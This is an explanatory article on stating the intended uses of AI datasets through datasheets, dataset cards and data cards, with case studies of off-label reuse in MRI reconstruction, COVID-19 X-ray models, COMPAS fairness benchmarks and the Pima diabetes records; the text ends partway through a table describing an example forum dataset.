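# Stating the intended uses of AI datasets, and the costs of using data for other purposes

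## What an intended use is and where it is written down

An AI dataset is a collection of data in a shared format, used to train or test a model. Its builders have some use in mind when they decide what to collect, how to label it and what to discard. A statement of intended use puts that use in writing. The best-known place for such a statement is the datasheet, a document that answers standard questions about a dataset's motivation, contents, collection, uses and upkeep, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018).

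A dataset's producer is the person or group that creates and releases it. A user is anyone who trains, tests or studies a model with it. The producer is often the first user, and a popular dataset may have thousands of others who never speak to the producer.

### What a dataset contains

Suppose the operators of an online forum want to train a model that ranks new posts so that human moderators read those most likely to be abusive first. They gather 10,000 comments, half of them abusive, to train it. Each comment is an example, or instance. Its label is "abusive" or "not abusive", the answer the model should learn to give. Metadata are facts about the examples, such as the date of a comment, or about the whole dataset, such as its language and licence.

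Some datasets include detailed metadata. TIMIT, a speech collection from the late 1980s, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers and lists each speaker's sex, race and dialect region, according to *Datasets* (2021), a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning. Datasets can also have no labels, as with the Pile, 800 gigabytes of English text for training language models, where each next word serves as the answer the model has to predict.

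Producers usually divide the examples into parts called splits. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the training split. During evaluation, the model answers examples from a test split that was not used in training, and evaluators count its mistakes. If the same examples were used for both, a model could score well by memorising them.

The way a dataset is split into training and test data implies a purpose. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its most common version. In the government data it came from, two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and five hundred high school students wrote the test digits. MNIST uses much the same images but mixes the two groups before splitting them. A good score on the older split meant that a model trained on the employees' writing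 could also read the students', while a good score on MNIST means that the model can read more digits from the same mixture.

A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MNIST was a benchmark from the start. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept a list of results on his website, and in February 1999 the error rates ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. Barocas and colleagues write that in most cases the creators of benchmarks do not intend them as training data, although nothing in the files prevents someone from training a commercial product on them. A producer may have designed a dataset only for training or only for evaluation.

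Preference data are a newer kind of data, important for chatbots. Each example is a pair of model answers with a mark for the one a person judged better. Developers use these comparisons to train models toward answers people prefer. AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, a catalogue entry on an Indian government data portal, describes a well-known case in which annotators marked which of an AI model's answers was more helpful or more harmless. These labels make sense only alongside the question the annotators were asked, since the more helpful answer may not be the more harmless one.

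### Intended, unsuitable and off-label use

An intended use is a task, setting and role (training or evaluation) for which the producer designed the dataset. The January 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets", by Gebru and colleagues, includes a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of face photographs. The task is pair matching, which means deciding whether two face images show the same person. The setting is photographs taken without control over the pose, the lighting or the subject's clothing. "Face recognition" would have been a vaguer answer because it also covers searching a large gallery for one individual, which is a different problem.

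An unsuitable use is one that the data cannot support or that the producer rules out, and it should be listed with the reason. The forum dataset cannot be used to estimate how common abuse is on the forum, because the operators chose the half-and-half mixture. They might also rule out using the model to ban members automatically, because they built the data for a system in which a human moderator decides. Permission would solve only the second problem. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both reasons by defining out-of-scope uses as those for which a dataset is known to be "inapplicable or inadvisable".

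They also distinguish intended use from usage rights, which are easily confused. A licence sets out what a user may legally do with the data. Anthropic's preference data carry the MIT licence, which allows almost any use but does not specify which tasks the comparisons suit.

Off-label use means using data published for one task for a different one. The phrase comes from medicine. In the United States, a company must show the regulator that a drug is safe and effective for its intended uses before selling it, as the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains. A doctor who prescribes the drug for something else is prescribing it off label. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to public databases in medical imaging. A magnetic resonance scanner records raw measurements, which software turns into a picture. Raw measurements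 are scarce, but finished pictures are plentiful because many databases exist for tasks such as classifying scans or outlining the structures in them. So some researchers compute artificial raw measurements from finished pictures and train picture-building algorithms on them. The review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (2024) also uses "off-label" to mean using a dataset for a task other than the one its makers designed it for.

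"Off label" describes a use that departs from the intended one, without implying that the use is a mistake. Doctors in the United States may legally prescribe drugs off label. The American Cancer Society's *off label drug use* explains that the regulator leaves this decision to their medical judgment, but warns that information about such uses can be limited and that patients may face higher risks. Similarly, someone who uses a dataset for an unintended purpose may well be right to do so, but has less information to go on and may face more risk.

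One of the most popular datasets in machine learning owes its popularity to a use other than the one it was collected for. In the 1920s and 1930s the botanist Edgar Anderson measured irises to study questions of taxonomy. His collaborator Ronald Fisher, who was more interested in statistics, published 150 of the measurements in 1936 to demonstrate a new method for telling groups apart. Tens of thousands of researchers have used them since, and Barocas and colleagues remark that most have no interest in irises. Regardless of Anderson's purpose, the data suited Fisher's method because the three species form fairly distinct clusters, one of them perfectly separable from the other two.

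The medical analogy makes a dataset's intended use seem more reliable than it is. A regulator checks the evidence behind a drug's label before approving it, whereas a dataset's producer writes the label alone and usually nobody approves it. An intended use therefore records what somebody designed the data to do, without showing that the data do it, so staying within the stated use is a weaker guarantee for a dataset than for a drug.

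### Where the demand for written purposes came from

Someone who knows a dataset's intended use has to write it down, because a reader can count the examples and inspect the labels but cannot tell from the file what the producer meant them for. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) classifies intended use as one of the "unobservable" aspects of a dataset for this reason.

In 2018 machine learning had no standard place to write down a dataset's intended uses. Database researchers had studied provenance, or where data come from, at length, but Gebru and colleagues found that people in machine learning rarely discussed it. They took the electronics industry as their model, where every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their 2020 draft uses capacitors as an example. An engineer can treat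 all types of capacitor as one idealised mathematical object on paper, but real capacitors differ from the ideal in ways that matter in some circuits and hardly at all in others, so the person choosing a part needs to know the differences. A variation too small to notice in one component can also have serious effects in a whole system. Datasets likewise end up in systems whose behaviour their producers never see.

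Electronic components also have international standards, which datasets lacked, that specify tests and manufacturing conditions in addition to the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues were clear that a dataset's datasheet does not verify what the dataset contains. It is the producer's account, and its value depends on the producer's knowledge and candour.

The questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, processing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The first question is about the dataset's purpose, with follow-ups on whether the producer had a specific task in mind or a specific gap to fill. A gap is something that existing datasets cannot do and the new one is meant to make possible. For the forum operators, it might be that the available collections of abusive text come from news sites, where people insult each other in different words. The later questions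 about uses cover suitable and unsuitable tasks.

"Datasheets for Datasets" aims to give users enough information to choose datasets well and to make producers think carefully about their work. The second aim explains some of the firmer advice from Gebru and colleagues. In the blank template that Microsoft distributes, they recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, so that producers notice potential problems early. In the paper, they oppose automating the answers, because a form filled in by software prompts no reflection.

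Gebru and colleagues revised the questions substantially over about two years. They first tried them on Labeled Faces in the Wild and a set of film reviews, then gave them to product teams at two large American technology companies and worked through them with lawyers. They reworded questions that invited a simple yes or no, and added the group of questions on uses late in the process. They also broke up a separate group on legal and ethical matters, because teams were more likely to answer such questions when they were spread among the others. The first draft went online on 23 March 2018, and the final text appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021.

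By then shorter formats were in use. A dataset card is a text file displayed on a dataset's main page on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts a large public library of models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*, producers can list languages, a licence and task categories in a block of metadata at the top of the file, and people searching the library can filter by them. The company's guide for authors, *Create a dataset card*, credits the idea to model cards, a similar form for documenting models.

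McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) describe the card's development in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*. In the first version, three of the eight sections answered the question "What is this dataset used for?" by covering the supported tasks, the original purpose and the languages. A revision added a "curation rationale" at the start of the account of the dataset's creation, to give context for every other choice on the card. The person who uploads a dataset to the library may not have produced it and so may not know its original purpose, a problem that datasheets mostly avoid. Empty sections therefore start with the words "More Information Needed", and other community members can fill them in later.

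A data card, in Google's format, is a structured summary of the essential facts about a dataset, arranged in blocks that become more detailed from left to right. Pushkarna and colleagues developed the format over 24 months, making 22 cards with 12 teams at Google. Their template covers 31 themes and separates the motivation for creating a dataset from its intended applications. This separation is useful because wanting to study abuse on forums, for example, is a motivation, while ranking posts for moderators is an application. They present the card as a complement to the longer datasheet.

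The newest format, a NIST draft from July 2026 by Amironesei and Dunietz, has a separate field for intended use, with subfields for the task, domain, limitations and out-of-scope uses. NIST plans to submit the finished text to the committees that write international AI standards, so datasets may eventually have standardized documentation, as capacitors have for a long time.

### Who relies on the statement

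Users need the intended use stated most directly, because they have to decide whether the data fit their own task. They need enough detail to compare the dataset's purpose with their own. Pushkarna and colleagues quote a reviewer who knew from a data card that a team had collected a dataset to evaluate a particular model, but could not tell which uses were suitable because the card did not explain what the model did.

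Many of the reviewers who decide whether to release a dataset, or whether a project may use it, will never open the files. To study fairness in computer vision, a research team at Google had 100,000 boxes drawn around people in 30,000 images, each box labeled with an annotator's impression of the person's gender and age range. Google's internal reviewers had to work out which uses of such sensitive labels were acceptable, and recommended that the team write a data card. The card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown", but the reviewers could not tell from that number whether this was a defect. They had to ask how annotators had chosen the label and what was normal for this kind of data.

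Auditors come after the data has been used, often from outside the organisation, so they need a statement of intended use specific enough to compare with what the organisation did. "For research purposes" gives them very little to compare. Amironesei and Dunietz say more generally that thorough documentation makes decisions easier to trace and attribute. Journalists and policy makers are in a similar position to auditors, and Gebru and colleagues name both as likely readers.

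*Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how machine learning researchers make and use datasets, defines data subjects as the people whose likenesses, words or representations a dataset contains. It distinguishes them from people who are not in the data but are affected by a model's decisions. Data subjects will also want to know whether a use matches what they agreed to. Gebru and colleagues therefore ask dataset producers to reproduce the exact wording of any consent, and to record whether people can later withdraw it for certain uses.

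These readers may know no machine learning, and the two card formats handle this in opposite ways. McMillan-Major and colleagues gave high priority to the people whose language is in a dataset, and revised their template several times so that someone without technical vocabulary could find and follow the information. Pushkarna and colleagues restrict data cards to readers who have access to technical expertise, and recommend separate explanations for people who use a product and may supply data through it. A forum member whose comment is among the 10,000 would then have to learn the dataset's purpose from another document.

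## How often datasets are used for other tasks, and what it costs

Off-label use is common in machine learning research. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that in most research areas, the majority of papers used datasets designed for another task. They measured how often this happens, but not the harm it causes. Evidence about the harm comes from individual cases, and it has been quantified in only some of them.

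### Counting borrowed datasets

Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning papers that Facebook's AI researchers and volunteers maintained. The catalogue lists the tasks each paper addresses, such as face recognition or machine translation, and the datasets it uses. A dataset's origin task is the one its producer designed it for, and a destination task is the task a later paper uses it for. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was designed as a benchmark for recognising and locating objects, but people who build image generators now regularly use it too.

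For each task, Koch and colleagues calculated an adoption proportion:

adoption proportion = A / (A + B)

Here A is the number of papers on the task that use datasets from other tasks, and B is the number that use datasets from the task itself. A second figure, the creation proportion, is the share of the datasets used for a task that were made specifically for that task. The calculation covered 133 tasks, 960 datasets and 20,747 papers.

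| Research area | Median adoption proportion | Median creation proportion |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology (general training techniques) | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Both figures can be above half because a few borrowed datasets get most of the use. Suppose researchers working on a task have made five datasets for it and borrowed three from other tasks. Their creation proportion is five eighths, or 62.5%. If 42 papers use one of the five and 58 use one of the three, the adoption proportion is 58%.

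Image generation is an extreme case. Only 7.49% of the papers on it evaluated their models on datasets developed for that task. Of the most popular datasets, only FFHQ, a collection of faces, was developed for image generation. Using datasets made for other tasks may do little harm when a model only has to produce pictures resembling those in the dataset.

It is unclear why language researchers borrow datasets so much less. Koch and colleagues suggest that language research communities are larger and perhaps more coherent, or that text is easier to collect and label than images.

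The medians are rough, because Papers With Code was a volunteer effort. Anyone could add a task, and software then searched papers for a dataset's name to find further uses of it. Koch and colleagues found the results noisy and discarded every use where the paper and the dataset shared no task label. Some of the most popular datasets, including MNIST and ImageNet, had no origin task in the catalogue, so two of the researchers read the original papers and assigned tasks to 90 datasets by hand.

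In a check of how much of the field the catalogue missed, it contained 58.9% of 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences. Those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly minor. Coverage was lower for the early years, with 38.9% of the papers from 2015 and 68.8% of those from 2020.

The answer also depends on how finely research is divided into tasks. The catalogue lists filling in missing parts of a picture and translating one picture into another as separate tasks, but both belong to image generation. Data that moves between them counts as borrowed only under the finer division. Koch and colleagues used broad tasks with more than 34 papers each. When they added the smaller broad tasks, the median adoption proportion rose to 69.7%. With all 1,025 tasks, broad and narrow, it reached 100%, but they do not take that figure seriously because the median task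 then had only seven papers. The 57.8% therefore looks more like a low estimate than a high one.

A bigger problem for studying intended use is that the catalogue does not separate researchers who adapt a dataset to its new task, for example by adding labels, from those who reuse it unchanged. Someone who relabels 10,000 forum comments for a new purpose has at least had to think about what that purpose requires, whereas someone who downloads the old labels may not have.

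Koch and colleagues could not tell whether adoption was rising or falling, because many tasks had too few papers in a single year. Their count also ends before it became common to train chatbots on preference data.

They do not call adoption harmful in itself. Shared datasets have been central to progress in machine learning methods, large ones are expensive to build, and only a few institutions can obtain medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. They worry that a borrowed dataset may not fit its new problem, and that so many people depend on the same few datasets. More than half of all the uses they counted went to datasets from twelve institutions. Face recognition research relied on a small group of datasets, two of which were no longer offered by 2021. When a popular dataset suits a task badly, the same mistake can appear in hundreds of papers, and comparing those papers will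 not reveal it.

### Finished MRI pictures as raw data

Shimron and colleagues quantified the harm of computing artificial raw measurements from finished magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) pictures. They borrowed the medical term "off-label" to describe this use. Understanding what goes wrong requires knowing roughly how a scanner makes a picture.

An MRI scanner measures how strongly the picture contains each of many wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the large areas of light and dark to narrow ones that carry fine detail. These measurements form a grid called k-space, with the broad patterns at the centre and the narrow ones towards the edges. The inverse Fourier transform adds the patterns together into a picture, and the Fourier transform turns a picture back into k-space measurements.

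Measuring the whole grid keeps the patient in the scanner for a long time, so scanners can measure only part of it, and an algorithm can reconstruct the picture. A scan that measures one sixth of the grid has an acceleration factor of 6. Researchers usually test such algorithms without a new scan. They delete most of the points from a complete grid, run the algorithm on the rest, and compare the result with the picture from the complete grid.

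This is a fair test if the complete grid came from a scanner. With a grid computed from a finished picture, it goes wrong in four steps:

1. The scanner's software surrounds the measured grid with zeros before making the picture. This is zero-padding, and it gives the picture more pixels without adding information. Many commercial scanners double the grid by default.
2. The software combines the signals from several receiver coils by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. The finished picture goes into a database.
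3. A researcher downloads the picture and applies the Fourier transform. The new grid is larger than the one the scanner measured. Because of the squaring, it also has values other than zero in the area where the zeros used to be, so it looks like a complete set of measurements.
4. The researcher deletes all but 17% of the points. The usual method keeps more points near the centre than near the edges, because reconstruction algorithms cope better with the errors this leaves. But all the scanner's real measurements now lie near the centre, so much more than 17% of them survive.

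Shimron and colleagues calculated how many more of the real measurements were kept. With doubled padding and sampling weighted mildly towards the centre, 24% were kept. With sampling weighted strongly towards the centre, 38% were kept, so the true acceleration was about 2.6 (1/0.38), while the researcher would report 6.

An algorithm makes fewer mistakes when it has more than twice as much real data to work with. To measure the effect, Shimron and colleagues took raw knee scans from FastMRI, a public database, and processed them in controlled amounts. They tried three well-known kinds of algorithm: compressed sensing, which looks for a simple picture that agrees with the measurements; dictionary learning, which assembles the picture from small patches; and a neural network. They trained and tested each algorithm separately on each version of the data, at a nominal acceleration of 4. Doubled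 padding lowered the error by 26% to 42%, depending on the algorithm and on how strongly the deletion favoured the centre.

Better tuning cannot explain the difference, because Shimron and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each version. Tuning dictionary learning alone took more than four weeks on 200 processors.

The usual error measure cannot detect the problem because it compares the reconstructed picture with a reference picture, pixel by pixel, and both come from the same processed data. A proper comparison would use the original scan, which the database never stored.

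Compression does similar damage. Databases often store pictures as JPEG files, a format that saves space by discarding some detail. The simpler pictures that result are easier to reconstruct, particularly for algorithms that search for simple pictures. As Shimron and colleagues compressed the data more heavily, the pictures looked worse but the error scores improved. At the default JPEG setting, the neural network's error fell by 30% even though the reconstructions looked much the same.

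The abstract of their paper speaks of up to 48% artificial improvement, but the JPEG results include a larger figure. With heavy compression, a quality setting of 20 where the default is 75, the fall in error ranged from 15% to 67%. These are the errors at an acceleration of 2, where the largest fall occurred:

| Algorithm | Error without compression | Error with heavy compression | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
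| Compressed sensing | 0.0091 | 0.0030 | −67% |
| Dictionary learning | 0.0114 | 0.0073 | −36% |
| Neural network | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | −44% |

Few databases are likely to compress medical images that heavily, so the 30% figure at the default setting is probably a better guide to ordinary practice.

Shimron and colleagues also tested whether the algorithms with flattering scores still worked on real scans. They gave neural networks trained on processed data the unprocessed version of the same test scans. With doubled padding in the training data, performance fell by up to 47%. The pictures were blurrier, and fine details of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage that doctors often need to examine, were barely visible.

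Researchers who use processed pictures can reasonably argue that they often want to know only which algorithm is best, and that the ranking should stay the same if all the algorithms benefit from the same processing. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sometimes useful, but reply that an acceleration factor is an absolute number, which people compare across papers. A team could claim good pictures at tenfold acceleration when the real figure was twofold. A more careful team using real measurements could not match that claim and might struggle to publish.

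They could have drawn a stronger reply from their own tables. At an acceleration of 2, the neural network's error on uncompressed data is 0.0064, against 0.0091 for compressed sensing. On heavily compressed data, compressed sensing does better, with an error of 0.0030 against the network's 0.0036. The ranking reverses because compression helps compressed sensing more than it helps the network. The network stays ahead at accelerations of 3 and 4, but the one reversal is enough to show that testing algorithms on the same dataset does not guarantee a fair comparison.

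Shimron and colleagues did not count how many published results suffer from these errors. They noticed the practice becoming more common while they were reviewing papers. They also point out that nearly three quarters of websites contain JPEG images, but this is weak evidence about medical databases.

A clear statement of purpose, such as "for outlining organs", might have made some people hesitate. But these researchers already knew they were working with finished pictures. They didn't know what the scanner software had done to the pictures, so they had no reason to think the difference mattered. Undisclosed processing was the main cause, though researchers were also tempted to use finished pictures because raw data was scarce. Shimron and colleagues therefore recommend first that those who publish data describe every processing step. A user who knows about the padding can remove it, and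 can sometimes find traces of it in the grid even without being told. Researchers also have somewhat less reason to use finished pictures now, since *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* lists several public datasets made for training reconstruction models.

### Children's X-rays in COVID-19 models

In 2020 many researchers tried to train models to recognise COVID-19 in chest images. They needed images of patients with and without the disease, and in several datasets the images of patients without it were of children.

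A team led by Michael Roberts of the University of Cambridge published a review of this work in 2021. The team found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and 62 after checking their quality, and judged that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use. Children are much less likely than adults to get COVID-19, so a model that compares sick adults with healthy children can score well by distinguishing adults from children. Roberts said this was all such a model could usefully do.

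The children's images were one of many faults. Some teams used too little data, trained and tested on the same images, or did not say where their images came from. The review therefore does not show how many of the 62 models failed because of the children's images.

Many of the images come from one collection. *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* describes it as 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five, taken during routine care at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Each image is labelled as normal lungs, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. *Explainable Machine Learning for COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification With Texture-Based Features Extraction* says researchers chose datasets that include children mainly because they separate viral from bacterial pneumonia. It adds that hospitals usually use less radiation for children, so their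 images can differ from adults' in ways unrelated to bones or lungs.

Doctors found the problem in one popular dataset almost by accident. In the project described in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, they were looking at maps of the image areas that most influenced a model's answers. Some maps highlighted the shoulders, which should be irrelevant to pneumonia, and the doctors recognised the growing ends of children's bones there. The project team then checked the dataset, a prize-winning collection on Kaggle, a data science competition website. All its "normal" and "viral pneumonia" images showed children, while the COVID-19 images showed mainly older adults. Its makers had taken the first two groups from the Guangzhou collection.

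The forum operators would have the same problem if they took their abusive comments from the forum and their harmless ones from an encyclopaedia. A model could tell the two apart by style without learning anything about abuse. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* concludes that models built like those in recent studies owe most of their performance to shortcuts, partly because the positive and negative images came from separate datasets. Testing on images from another hospital may not expose the problem, because the same shortcuts can work there too.

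It is harder to say how much this inflated the published results. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, noted that reported accuracies were often well over 90% and set out to test how much of that came from bias in the data. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, detected significant bias in some of the released datasets and warned that the published results might be too optimistic. None of these warnings isolates the effect of age, and a model could also have picked up differences between scanners or hospitals.

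The Guangzhou collection predates the pandemic, so its producers could not have listed COVID-19 detection as an unsuitable use. They could have written that the images suit models for young children and should not serve as a comparison group for adults. But the Kaggle collection was made from several earlier datasets, and people who downloaded it had to trace its sources to learn the patients' ages. A warning on the original would have reached them only if the Kaggle collection's makers had copied it.

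Users may go ahead with a dataset even when they know the patients are children. *UMLF-COVID*, which presents a model for identifying COVID-19 patients from X-rays, states that one of its test datasets came from children aged one to five, but still uses it for validation. One paper does not prove that disclosure is useless, but this one suggests that stating a fact about the patients is less effective than a warning that explains why the fact matters.

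Haste made these problems worse. James Rudd, a senior researcher on the Cambridge review, said that people were hungry for information early in the pandemic and that some publications were no doubt rushed. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) examined 19 datasets and also linked careless mixing to the eagerness for early results.

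The same problem could happen again. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, an overview of the wider field, warns that confounding in public X-ray data is not unique to COVID-19. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* uses a benchmark called PneumoniaMNIST, which also consists of 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five from Guangzhou, though its name doesn't indicate that the patients are children.

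### COMPAS as a general test of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated whether the tool's scores were biased against Black defendants, and published its data. The data cover people whom COMPAS scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), ProPublica took their criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth.

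ProPublica assembled the COMPAS data to examine one tool in one county. Computer scientists soon began using the data to test general methods for making algorithms fairer. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists COMPAS among the three most common fairness datasets. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model to predict which defendants will be arrested again, apply their method, and report a smaller gap in error rates between Black and white defendants.

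*It's COMPASlicated*, a 2021 paper by Bao, Zhou and other specialists in computer science and criminal justice, explains why such an experiment may mean little. The model should predict new offences, but the data record new arrests. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop, so the labels are wrong more often for some groups than for others. A method could therefore equalise the measured error rates while the true rates remain unequal. Past arrests, which the model uses to make its predictions, have the same defect. The data also leave out people whom judges chose to hold in jail, because nobody can observe whether they would have been arrested again if released.

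The dataset's two-year observation period also causes problems. Courts use tools like COMPAS to decide what happens to a defendant before trial, but the dataset includes arrests made after defendants' cases had closed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in handling the two years. A two-year rearrest rate should include only people who can be followed for two years, but ProPublica applied this rule only to people with no new arrest. Suppose COMPAS scored two people on the same day, 18 months before the records end, and the police arrested one of them again after a month. The dataset keeps that person and drops the other, which makes reoffending look more common than it was. Researchers had been using the data for about three years, apparently without checking them closely.

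Bao and colleagues cannot say how much these defects distort any particular result, because there is no correct record of who committed new crimes. Some odd findings on COMPAS also have other causes. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports that averaging over many models left a gap in false positive rates between groups of only 1.8% to 3%, smaller than in much of the literature. It attributes this difference to wide variation in single models from one training run to the next, which could mislead researchers on a well-suited dataset too.

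Some users of a dataset give little thought to its subject. Several standard methods define fairness as giving people in each group an equal chance of the "positive" outcome, such as getting a loan. In the COMPAS data, the positive label means high risk. Bao and colleagues report that one of them, while reviewing for leading conferences, several times saw manuscripts that treated a prediction of high risk as the outcome a defendant would prefer.

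A statement of purpose might not have stopped this, because a famous article had already explained ProPublica's purpose. Nor could a statement have disclosed the two-year mistake, which ProPublica had not noticed. Bao and colleagues want datasheets for criminal justice data, but they attribute the popularity of COMPAS more to incentives. After a well-known paper uses a dataset, later papers repeat the experiment so that readers can compare results. Reviewers come to expect the experiment, and leaving it out can get a paper rejected. Reviewers may also ask for another experiment with less than a week to do it, which favors COMPAS because it is free, has demographic labels and counts as "real-world" data.

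*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the criticisms by Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS. The paper improves on an earlier method whose inventors had used COMPAS, so a comparison required the same data. It presents the results only as a technical comparison and adds a caveat about the labels. This choice is defensible for a single team, but if every team makes it, researchers will never stop using COMPAS as a benchmark.

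Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use criminal justice data as a generic example. They recommend that reviewers who want an experiment encourage a well-designed simulation when no real dataset is relevant. They do not object to research on COMPAS itself, ideally done with people who know how courts work.

### The Pima diabetes records

In the cases so far, reusing data for another purpose led to wrong or doubtful results. Even when the data work well for the new purpose, reusing them can harm the people they describe.

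Radin (2017) tells the history of the Pima Indian Diabetes Dataset in *Digital Natives*. The data come from the medical records of members of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, who call themselves Akimel O'odham and whom outsiders named Pima. In the 1870s and 1880s, settlers' dams cut off the river that watered their farms. The community later developed extremely high rates of diabetes, and from the 1960s public health researchers treated the reservation as a kind of laboratory for studying the disease. Members took part in US National Institutes of Health studies for many years.

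The records then became a standard dataset for testing algorithms. Radin, a historian of medicine, learned of this use by chance from a mathematician who was helping New York's power company predict underground fires and the explosions that faulty electric cables can cause. The mathematician tested her algorithms on free public datasets, including "Pima". The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, which hosted Radin's project, notes that statisticians value the data for their quantitative complexity and have no interest in their content.

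Statistically, the case resembles that of Anderson's irises, which generations of statisticians have used without being interested in flowers. Diabetes records may work as well as any other data for testing whether one algorithm separates two groups better than another. Radin objects that the people who supply data do not always benefit from it or help decide how it is used. In this case, people gave information about their bodies to research on an illness that afflicted them, and others used it for unrelated projects. She sees this as a continuation of older patterns, in which settlers took what was useful from Indigenous communities.

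Some communities think people have a legitimate interest in what happens to their records even when nobody is hurt. Radin mentions a code of ethics drawn up by the San people of southern Africa, who refuse to give researchers broad consent to reuse data for purposes outside the original agreement. On this view, patients could object to an algorithm being tested on their old records, even though the test takes nothing away from them and may lead to safer streets.

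A clearer statement of purpose would probably have changed little here, since the dataset's name already includes the people and the disease. Researchers used the dataset because it was free, well known and complex enough to be a useful test. A record of what the patients had agreed to, and whom to ask about other uses, would have addressed Radin's concern more directly. The patients' agreement might have ruled out the tests, or the community might have gladly permitted them.

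### Kinds of cost and their causes

None of the four problems came mainly from the lack of a stated purpose. Their causes differed, and so did the remedies most likely to have worked.

| Case | Kind of cost | Main cause | Likeliest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI pictures | Scores too good, and worse pictures from real scans | Undisclosed processing | A full list of processing steps |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Models that recognise age or source instead of disease | Merged datasets and haste | Patients' ages and a reasoned warning, copied into every merged version |
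| COMPAS | Claims about fairness that the data cannot support | Publishing incentives | Reviewers who accept other tests |
| Pima records | People lose their say over records of their bodies | Convenience | Consent terms and someone to ask |

Convenience plays some part in all of them. *Data and its (dis)contents* quotes a data scientist who described the general attitude as "if it is available to us, we ingest it." Producers can do little about that attitude or about what reviewers expect, but they do control how much they disclose. The MRI and X-ray cases suggest that users most need the facts that would change their minds about using the data, such as padding in a scan or the age of a patient. For example, "For outlining organs" states only the purpose of the images, so a producer could add "Not for testing reconstruction, because the scanner software has padded and combined the measurements"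 to explain what would go wrong.

The evidence for these problems varies in strength. Shimron and colleagues changed one thing at a time and measured the result, so their figures show cause and effect, though only for knee scans and three algorithms. The X-ray studies show that models learned the wrong thing, but they don't separate the effect of age from that of other differences. The COMPAS data has documented errors, but there is no measure of how many conclusions they overturned. Radin's argument is historical and ethical, so an error rate would not settle it.

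Investigators wrote about these cases because something had gone wrong, while the count by Koch and colleagues includes every borrowed dataset, harmful or not. Together, they therefore don't show that more than half of machine learning research is unsound. Much of this borrowing is probably harmless. For example, the developers of *PLUTO*, a program that finds the lungs in side-view chest X-rays, used images that a US health institute had gathered for detecting tuberculosis in children. They say it also works on adults. The images suit this task because they show the lungs, whose position does not depend on whether the diagnosis is right. Estimating the overall harm would require a random sample of borrowed datasets, with a check in each case of whether the borrowing changed the result.

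## Stating the gap and the tasks before collecting data

Before collection begins, a producer can still easily change the sample, the labels or the whole plan. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) recommends deciding what the data must do before deciding how to get it. The paper borrows this distinction from software engineering, where the need for a function that returns a sorted list is a requirement, and the choice of a sorting method is a design decision. It places the search for existing datasets in the design stage, because a producer must state what the data must do before judging whether existing datasets leave a gap.

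### Defining the task

Researchers often refer to a task by a short name, such as "abuse detection". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a task more strictly, as a mapping from possible inputs to possible outputs. A producer can describe the mapping in words or provide a dataset of example inputs with their correct outputs. People in machine learning tend to rely on the examples. Barocas and colleagues likewise call the dataset part of the problem formulation, because it determines which problem people solve. But if the data are the only definition of the task, they fit it automatically, so nobody can say which examples are missing or wrong.

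For someone who has to collect data, the description needs more than an input and an output. The forum operators from the earlier example could fill in six fields:

| Field | Entry for the forum dataset |
|---|---|
| Input | One English comment, with the comment it answers |
| Output | A score that puts comments in order, likeliest abuse first |
| Population | Public comments by members of this forum, not private messages |
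| Setting | A daily queue, which volunteer moderators read from the top |
| Role | Training only |
| Decision | Which comments a moderator reads first; the moderator decides what to remove |

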